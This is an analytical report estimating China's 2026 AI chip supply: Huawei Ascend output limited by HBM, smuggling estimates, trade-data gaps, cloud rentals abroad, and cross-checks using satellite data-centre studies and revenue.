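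Those 100,000 wafers give 1.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, and with XMC's contribution that makes about 1.36 million:

1,360,000 ÷ 4 × 0.80 ≈ 270,000 chips

This is close to Epoch AI's own median of 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM.

The result depends on Huawei selling the 96 GB version. The 144 GB version needs twelve-layer stacks, so the same number of good dies would make at most 160,000 chips.

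CXMT's memory may also be too slow. The 950DT's bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s requires 1 TB/s from each of its four stacks. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. A standard HBM3 stack provides about 0.82 TB/s, so four would give the chip only about 3.3 TB/s. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that is faster than the industry standard, which would solve this problem if CXMT can make it in quantity.

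### Two million stacks or seven million

Forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of three. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula's best guess was 7 million from all Chinese manufacturers, or about 600,000 chips. They call the 7 million "dies", but their arithmetic only works if they mean stacks:

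7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 610,000 chips

Seven million single DRAM dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for roughly 77,000 chips at the assumed packaging yield of 70%. Patel and colleagues' range leaves out packaging losses, so the two chip forecasts look closer together than the memory forecasts they are based on.

The wider scope explains little of the gap if XMC makes only a tenth as much as CXMT. Timing and yield are more likely causes. At 16 stacks per wafer, 7 million stacks would take about 440,000 wafers, or more than 36,000 a month for a whole year. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have less capacity than that even in December 2026. But assuming 30,000 wafers a month for the whole year and an overall yield of 30% would give almost exactly 7 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula don't break their estimate down into wafers and yields, so it is unclear whether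 they made these assumptions.

Expectations for CXMT were also higher in 2025. *Scaling the Memory Wall* predicted that by the end of that year CXMT would have as much capacity as Micron for making HBM's vertical connections. Ten months later, the same research firm put CXMT's HBM capacity at the end of 2025 at only 5,000 wafers a month.

Later evidence favours the lower forecast. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3 and thought it might skip to HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT was producing HBM3E in small quantities. At the end of October, one of Reuters' sources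 expected "limited production" within two months. On 25 November, Downing's (2026) *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* reported that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

Even 2 million stacks now looks optimistic for 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would require about 1.2 million stacks, and for Huawei to package those within the year, CXMT and XMC would have had to make most of them by the autumn. Downing adds that Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, so some of the memory in its new chips could still be foreign.

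### What the 950PR gives up

Huawei can also get around the shortage by using less HBM. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the chip uses a kind of memory that CXMT already makes in huge quantities. At the density of SK Hynix's DDR4, a wafer might yield 2,000 GB of usable memory. Supplying 750,000 chips a year with 128 GB each would take about 4,000 wafers a month, little more than 1% of CXMT's capacity. Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed a special memory for Huawei that matches no industry standard.

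The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth. This matters most in decode for a single user. Suppose that the chip has to read 40 GB of weights, the model's stored numbers, for every piece of text. Ignoring everything except memory bandwidth, the three chips could write at these speeds:

| Chip | Bandwidth | Time to read 40 GB | Pieces of text a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 25 ms | 40 |
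| 910C | 3.2 TB/s | 12.5 ms | 80 |
| 950DT | 4.0 TB/s | 10 ms | 100 |

A data centre can produce more answers with slow memory by serving many users at once, because each chip then reads the weights once for all of them. With 8-bit numbers, each weight takes one byte and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every answer in progress. At the 1,000 TFLOPS that Huawei promised, the 950PR can do 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it would have to write about 310 answers at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The 950DT would need only 125. Each answer also needs its own space in memory for the conversation so far, which limits how many fit on a chip.

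Prefill largely avoids this problem because the chip processes many pieces of a prompt at once and reads the weights once for all of them. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at decode. An operator can pass each request from the 950PR to the 950DT only if it has enough of both chips.

Patel and colleagues are more critical of LPDDR, which they consider unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing those attempts is mostly decode. Adding 950PRs to 950DTs therefore overstates the number of chips China has for this kind of training.

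### Smuggled memory

According to Grunewald and Akula, several Taiwanese companies reportedly exploited the export rule's exception for packaged HBM in late 2024 and early 2025. The companies attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the memory and put it in their own chips. Wang and colleagues, citing conversations with people in the industry, say that HBM also reaches China through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Stan cites a November 2026 report by The Information that describes decoy processors and a route through Hong Kong.

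There is thus decent evidence that smuggling happens, but very little about how much. Epoch AI's estimate starts from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which analysts allege were involved. It treats any revenue above their normal level as payment for smuggled HBM, divides by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and gives Huawei 80% of the result. For 2026, this produces enough memory for 80,000 950DTs. Working backwards with a packaging yield of 80%:

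80,000 × 96 GB ÷ 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 12 million GB

12 million GB × $15 = $180 million

Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says it should be treated as a scenario. That caution is justified because a distributor's revenue can also jump when it sells more ordinary memory or when prices rise. Rising prices could well explain a jump in 2026, since CXMT's average selling price rose by 57% in the first quarter.

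The assumed price is also doubtful. Grunewald and Akula value the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 at a little over $1 billion, or about $9 per GB. Reuters' sources say HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, which suggests well over $15 per GB. A Shenzhen broker in Stan's article quoted "about $4,000". If that was for a single 24 GB stack, it is eleven times what Epoch AI assumes, although a broker's price includes margins that a distributor doesn't receive. At $60 per GB, the same $180 million would buy enough HBM for only 20,000 chips.

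The estimate could also be too low. The two distributors' accounts don't show memory that smugglers buy elsewhere. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday route had closed, because revenue had returned to normal, but they warned that other routes could exist. If Huawei's clients bring their own HBM, as Stan reports, some Huawei chips may also contain memory that Huawei didn't buy.

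### Epoch AI's total for 2026

Epoch AI adds these sources together to get a median of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026. The table converts the chips to H100e using 16-bit speeds for the 910C and the promised 8-bit speed for the 950 series, and rounds the results.

| Source of memory | Chip | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Press report of Huawei's plans |
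| Foreign stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 | Stockpile estimate, plus distributors' revenue |
| CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Forecast of HBM wafers |
| Smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

The leftover stockpile could support only 280,000 of the 430,000 910Cs. To account for the other 150,000, Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM went into 910Cs in 2025, which saved more of the stockpile for 2026. In all, the estimate relies on the distributors' revenue for 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips.

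About a third of the chips use foreign memory, but they provide about 42% of the computing power because the 910C is the fastest of the three. Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei would need about 650,000 more 950s a year to replace those 910Cs.

Half of the chips don't use HBM, so the memory calculation is little help in estimating their number. The figure of 750,000 for these chips comes from a Tom's Hardware report of what Huawei planned to ship, so weak demand or a shortage of processor dies could make the real number smaller. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total is also based on Huawei's plans.

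The autumn's news casts the most doubt on the estimate of 240,000 950DTs with domestic HBM. If CXMT and XMC deliver their stacks too late for Huawei to package any in 2026, and nothing replaces them, the total falls to about 1.26 million chips.

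## Counting imported, smuggled and rented chips

Even an exact figure for domestic production would greatly understate the computing power that Chinese developers use. In a count that ChinaTalk published in the first half of 2026, Chinese-designed chips provided 904,000 H100e, about a third of the total. Chinese companies also buy foreign chips legally, get others from smugglers, and rent more in foreign data centres.

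| Source of chips | H100e (median) | Range | In China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Yes |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Yes |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | No |

"Rented" is a loose label, because ChinaTalk includes in this category clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves in other countries. All of these chips are outside China but have users inside it. The location matters because a company can keep using a chip smuggled into China until the chip breaks, while new rules can end its access to one in Malaysia.

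### Legal imports

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. The main exception is the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

| Chip | Sold legally to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–22 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–23 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–23 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
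| Nvidia H20 | 2024–25 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The H20 accounts for three quarters of these chips but less than half of their H100e, because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to satisfy the export rules. China's H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The H100e total is therefore a poor measure of how well China can run finished models.

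ChinaTalk's count also predates the H200 deliveries of 2026. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October would be 80,000 H200s, or about 80,000 H100e. Any of these chips stuck in Hong Kong without electricity do not yet add computing capacity.

### From known smuggling cases to a total

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) extended the count to the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China at that time.

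Epoch AI makes two separate estimates and blends them. The first adds up chips that reportedly left the legitimate supply chain, using indictments and press investigations. These cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost 90% of the computing power:

- US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, though prosecutors also allege that most of the front company's orders ended up there.
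- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be worth 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown publicly that they are in China.

The Megaspeed case also shows how easily an analyst could count a chip twice. If Chinese customers used the 86,000 chips remotely, those chips count as rented. The other 50,000 count as smuggled only if they entered China.

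Epoch AI allows for doubtful allegations by counting between half and all of the Supermicro hardware, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate. With the midpoint of each range, and about 30,000 H100e from the smaller cases, this gives:

(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.80 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%:

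153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median for this method is 530,000. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the result.

The 25% is partly an analogy with other hidden crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects smuggling to come to light more often than shipments get stopped, because catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier deals. But no one knows the real rate, and Epoch AI allows anything from 10% to 80%:

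153,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 1.5 million

153,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 190,000

These results are close to the range of 180,000 to 1.6 million in Epoch AI's simulation of this method, so the detection rate alone could account for most of that range. The upper end is so far from the median because lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e, while raising it to 80% removes only about 420,000. According to a footnote in the same report, the highest plausible rate is 60%, which would raise the lower end to about 255,000 and leave the upper end unchanged.

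A single detection rate may also be too simple. A 25% rate would mean that smuggling equal to four or five Supermicro cases went unnoticed. This is possible, but very large schemes involve many people and a lot of paperwork, so investigators probably find them more often than small ones. If so, dividing the two largest cases by 25% exaggerates the total.

The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another a single order of 2,000. Following CNAS, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips that each sells in a year. For 2024 it allows 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. Values near the middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale,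 give:

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total for that year to about 146,000. For 2025 it allows for some much larger sellers, because the Financial Times reported that one company had sold almost $400 million of chips while the H20 was banned. The median estimate for the two years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

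Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the first. This narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because a high draw from one method is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated. If only one method is right and we don't know which, the range should cover most of both, or roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

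ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 452,000 H100e gives Epoch AI's estimate only limited support, because ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, whose method Epoch AI also borrowed. ChinaTalk's estimate is also sensitive to single news stories, and the Supermicro case alone raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

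Documents confirm only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, because it counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

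Some smuggled chips may also leave China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. Estimates based on Chinese sellers could mistakenly include these chips, though there is no sign that there are many of them.

### What trade statistics can add

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear twice in official statistics, as a Malaysian export and a Chinese import. Comparing the two records can reveal hidden trade that no one has caught. The comparison works best when only one side has a reason to lie. An exporter of restricted chips may misreport them to evade American law and, since 2025, Malaysia's own permit requirement, while the buyer in China has less to hide from Chinese customs.

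In September 2026, Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied this method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest smuggling cases, $3.2 billion would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. These chips can't simply be added to the 660,000, because Megaspeed's data centres were in Malaysia and its missing chips may be part of the same gap.

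Several innocent causes could also produce a gap:

- China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sent them. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and ships it through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.
- The two countries may classify the same goods differently, for instance as servers and as computer parts. Malaysia may also leave out goods that only pass through its ports.
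- Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't.
- Goods that leave in December can arrive in January.

Freight and timing are much too small to explain a sixfold gap, but the first two causes could matter a lot. Some of the servers may also have been legal, since Nvidia could sell the H20 to China until April 2025. Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling, which is a weaker claim than saying smuggled chips account for the whole gap. An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia recorded a matching rise in server exports to Hong Kong.

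Recording goods by origin can greatly change trade figures. *No Red Flags*, a December SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China records it as Taiwanese, while Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. That difference alone doesn't make the shipment illegal. The article also notes that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which China may import freely.

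The best evidence that the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian records contained AI chips is their price. They were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and this average rose sharply in 2026. In Epoch AI's two largest cases, an eight-chip Nvidia server cost about $250,000 to $270,000. H20s cost only about $12,000 each, or less than $100,000 for eight. If the records count whole servers, the 2026 shipments must therefore have been mostly powerful AI servers, not H20 servers. The same argument doesn't necessarily apply to the 2024 and 2025 trade that Juniewicz studied.

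Nanos and colleagues estimate that the value visible in public statistics is at least about $11 billion in 2026. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, that would be 620,000 to 720,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's median for the previous two years combined. They call the public data "infallible", which is too strong for records with so many possible mismatches. They also say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At an assumed 1.5 kW per chip, including the surrounding equipment, that would be about a million chips. This larger claim relies partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

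Customs officers have intercepted very little by comparison. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars, reports that Malaysian officers seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) in June 2026. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. Together, the seizures equal about 0.2% of the $11 billion. In both cases the servers were falsely declared as components, which supports the idea that hidden exports cause at least part of the gap.

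### China's share by location

Customs data can also show roughly where the world's AI chips have gone. In October 2026, Epoch AI released an explorer that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's smuggling report allows a rough check. There, 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world total, which implies 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. China's legal imports and domestic chips come to about 1.2 million. With the smuggled chips:

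(1.2 million + 0.66 million) ÷ 22 million ≈ 8%

China's share would be about 5% without the smuggled chips, and about 13% with the chips that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies use abroad. The figure can therefore more than double depending on which chips are counted.

A total also depends on when it was published. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data only on 30 April 2026. Two weeks earlier, it corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, more than its median estimate for smuggled chips.

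### Chips rented abroad

Rented computing power does not appear in Chinese customs records, and cloud companies don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers and got no useful answer. The US government may not have known either. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still mapping these rentals, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to them.

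*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds rather than a best guess. It starts from the 16 million H100e that belong to major American cloud providers and estimates how much could be left for Chinese companies after American labs have rented their share. The result is between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the most that Chinese companies could conceivably be renting, and is not evidence that they rent anything close to it.

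ChinaTalk gets its narrower range of 600,000 to 1.8 million by adding up known projects, then multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Like Epoch AI's detection rate, this multiplier is largely a guess. The most uncertain of the known projects is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and tender documents provide clues about data centres in America and Europe.

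ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that distance hardly matters for training, and is probably right, because the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building. The developer in Beijing only needs to send instructions and receive results. The reader considers China's restrictions on sending user data abroad a more serious obstacle.

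The most widely reported forecast comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on a South China Morning Post report, IFP estimated China's remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. IFP expected China's total, including domestic, imported and smuggled chips, to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period. Rentals would provide 1.8 million of that 4.2 million increase.

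ServerNews published these figures on 26 October 2026, three weeks before BIS released its rule on remote access. The forecast for 2027 therefore describes what might have happened without the rule. If nothing else changed, IFP's total for 2027 would fall to 7.0 million if rentals stayed at 1 million, and to 6.0 million if they stopped. IFP used the study to call for tighter limits on foreign cloud access, so a high forecast supported its case.

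Rentals had become harder to arrange even before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 9 November 2026) reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. Since the rule came out, according to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't deliver AI servers already on order. Operators that had taken on Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia hardware, and lenders have paused financing for similar projects. Growth to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 now looks unlikely unless BIS grants licences generously.

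*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates that closing all of these routes would widen the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. This scenario combines strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access with an end to H200 licences. If American computing power is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have half as much as they would otherwise.

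## Checking the estimate against data centres, revenue and orders

The production estimates so far work forwards from wafers and memory. An analyst can also work backwards from sales and data centres, because somebody has to buy each chip, house it, power it and cool it. If Huawei has sold about 1.5 million Ascends since the start of 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, it should have the revenue to match, and China should have data centres with enough space, power and cooling for the chips.

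Agreement between the chip supply estimate and the figures used to check it is good evidence only if they don't share inputs. In practice they often share some, so each check has to consider both whether the figures match and whether they could have disagreed despite the shared inputs.

### From rooftop fans to H100e

In a study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) apply this approach to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They bought high-resolution satellite images of its three zones, which contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. They leave out the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need much more cooling. That leaves four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.

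The next step is to work out how much heat that equipment can remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes a model that predicts the capacity of a cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Epoch AI fitted the model to the specifications of hundreds of products. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power they can draw:

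IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by servers and networking. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. For the four Horinger buildings, the result is 286 MW.

A finished building may still be empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs of activity. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because the blades move in the short time between the satellite's recordings of each colour. Three of the four buildings showed such signs by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start operating by December.

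Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the database entry for the campus, also allows for empty racks. It uses the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone, about 76%:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The three active buildings account for 170 MW of this. Dividing by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's results imply about 1.5 kW per chip:

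170 MW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 113,000 chips

Cottier and Bye put the mix at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e for a 910C and about 0.30 for a 910B:

(105,000 × 0.76) + (8,000 × 0.30) ≈ 82,000 H100e

Their published figure is 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimate that the campus had used 11% of the 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, allowing four months between sale and deployment.

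### How accurate is the power estimate?

The cooling model has done well where Epoch AI could check it. At a Google data centre in Omaha, it estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. In cases with a less direct reference, such as a known number of chips, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it tuned the model on some of these cases, so errors at new sites could be larger. It also once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for the building's size.

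The occupancy rate matters about as much. Huawei may fill its own AI buildings faster than other companies in the zone fill theirs. If every rack were full, the estimate would rise by about a third, to 107,000 H100e.

Power per chip seems less uncertain. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 MW, or 1.44 kW each. But Epoch AI's own entries differ slightly. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another campus in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW and an estimated 123,000 H100e. This is 17% more computing power per megawatt than at Horinger, although Epoch AI assumes nearly the same chips at both.

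### What the study can and cannot test

The power capacity in megawatts comes from satellite images, which don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye infer the mix of chips from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time. Those estimates rest largely on outside analysts such as SemiAnalysis and Bernstein, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. If the analysts are wrong about when Huawei moved from the 910B to the 910C, the Horinger estimate would be wrong too. The 11% share uses the same sales estimates for both the mix and the total.

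The study could have contradicted the production total only if the campus had held an implausibly large share of it. If Huawei had sold half as many 910Cs as Epoch AI estimates, Horinger would hold about 23% of them, which is high for one campus but quite possible for Huawei's flagship site. If Huawei had sold twice as many, the share would be about 6%, which is also plausible. The study therefore makes very low totals less likely but does almost nothing to rule out high ones.

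The VNET campus is a tougher test. If all its chips were 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each, its 123,000 H100e would require about 162,000 of them. The buildings opened between July and December 2025, so assuming a four-month delay between sale and opening, Huawei must have sold the chips by August. Epoch AI's estimates of 50,000 910Cs in 2024 and 600,000 in 2025 imply about 450,000 by then, if sales were steady through the year. One campus would have received more than a third of them. That is hard to believe, and the most doubtful assumption seems to be that the chips are all 910Cs. Epoch AI names ByteDance only as a speculative owner, and ByteDance has also bought many Nvidia chips.

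Disclosures of chip counts avoid the problem. A Huawei director said the company had installed 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou by August 2025. If most of them were 910Bs, they equal about 40% of the 600,000 910Bs in Epoch AI's estimate. This count gives a minimum that doesn't depend on any analyst's model. A similar count may soon be possible at Horinger, where the next building can reportedly hold 100,000 cards and will use Ascend 950 chips. For the existing buildings there, tender documents or delivery records that listed the chip model and quantity would also remove the circularity.

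Without such documents, a census of Chinese AI data centres would help most. Their total power, minus that of sites known to use Nvidia chips, would put an upper limit on how many Ascends could be running. Epoch AI's database is far from such a census. Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the sites are American. A census would also have to distinguish empty buildings from those filled with chips. Tom's Hardware points out that China can put up a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At 1.5 kW per chip, a gigawatt would power about 670,000 chips, equal to most of the 812,000 that Tom's Hardware says Huawei shipped in 2025.

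### Dividing revenue by price

Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. The forecast was based on orders Huawei had received by about the end of April, most of them for the 950PR. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (Arámburo, 2026, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*).

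Prices are also second-hand. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), another Reuters story, puts the 950PR at around 50,000 yuan (about $7,400 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar) and a premium version with HBM at around 70,000 yuan (about $10,300). (The story also describes the ordinary 950PR's memory as "traditional DDR", which supports Epoch AI's view that the chip doesn't use HBM.) For 2025, dividing $7.5 billion by the 805,000 Ascends that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship gives an average of about $9,300 per chip.

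The 950DT could cost much more. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values an order for 160,000 of them at $2.56 billion, or exactly $16,000 each. The round figure suggests that someone multiplied the quantity by an assumed price. By September, Huawei was reportedly quoting about $37,000 for a single card.

| Assumed average price | Where the price comes from | Chips for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
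| $7,400 | 950PR, March 2026 | 1.6 million |
| $9,300 | All Ascends, 2025 | 1.3 million |
| $10,300 | Version with HBM, March 2026 | 1.2 million |
| $16,000 | 950DT, estimated value of DeepSeek's order | 750,000 |
| $37,000 | 950DT, September 2026 quote | 320,000 |

The last two prices are poor guides to the average, since most orders were for the cheaper 950PR. That leaves roughly 1.2 to 1.6 million chips, a range that includes Epoch AI's median of 1.5 million for 2026. Pricing Epoch AI's mix of models separately, with an assumed $10,000 for a 910C, gives:

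(750,000 × $7,400) + (430,000 × $10,000) + (320,000 × $10,300) ≈ $13.1 billion

This is within 10% of Huawei's forecast, but the match depends on March prices. The total would be about $15 billion if the 950DT sold for $16,000, and nearly $22 billion if it sold for $37,000. The price of the 950PR has also risen, by about 20% according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

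The two sides of the comparison are also not fully independent, because the revenue forecast and half of Epoch AI's total both depend on what Huawei expected to ship. Their agreement can't show that SMIC and the memory makers will deliver. Because eight months pass between wafer and finished chip, some of the orders may not become revenue until 2027.

An older report of Huawei's plans points to fewer chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg story saying Huawei would make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. With two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips, which would have to sell for $15,000 each to bring in $12 billion. Huawei's switch to smaller dies may explain the difference. If Bloomberg's sources meant 665 mm² dies, the same area of silicon would hold about 2.7 million of the 400 mm² dies used in the 950, enough for 1.3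 million chips.

Cambricon publishes both its revenue and its unit sales, so its figures show how large the error in a revenue check can be. After excluding small chips for devices outside data centres, Epoch AI finds that Cambricon sold its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, for an average of 46,560 yuan in 2024 and 58,760 yuan in 2025. Dividing 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would give 139,000 chips instead of 110,000. Cunningham's outside estimate is 142,000, more than the 117,436 units of all kinds that Cambricon reported selling.

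Cambricon's prices also raise doubts about Huawei's figures. The Siyuan 590 cost about $8,500 in 2025 and provides roughly 0.26 H100e, so its price was about $33,000 per H100e. Dividing Huawei's $7.5 billion in revenue by Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e for that year gives only $14,000. At Cambricon's price per H100e, Huawei's revenue would cover about 230,000 H100e. Cambricon's chip may be faster than Epoch AI assumes, since its reported 16-bit speed would make it 0.35 H100e, but this would explain only part of the difference. Epoch AI may also be counting too many Ascends.

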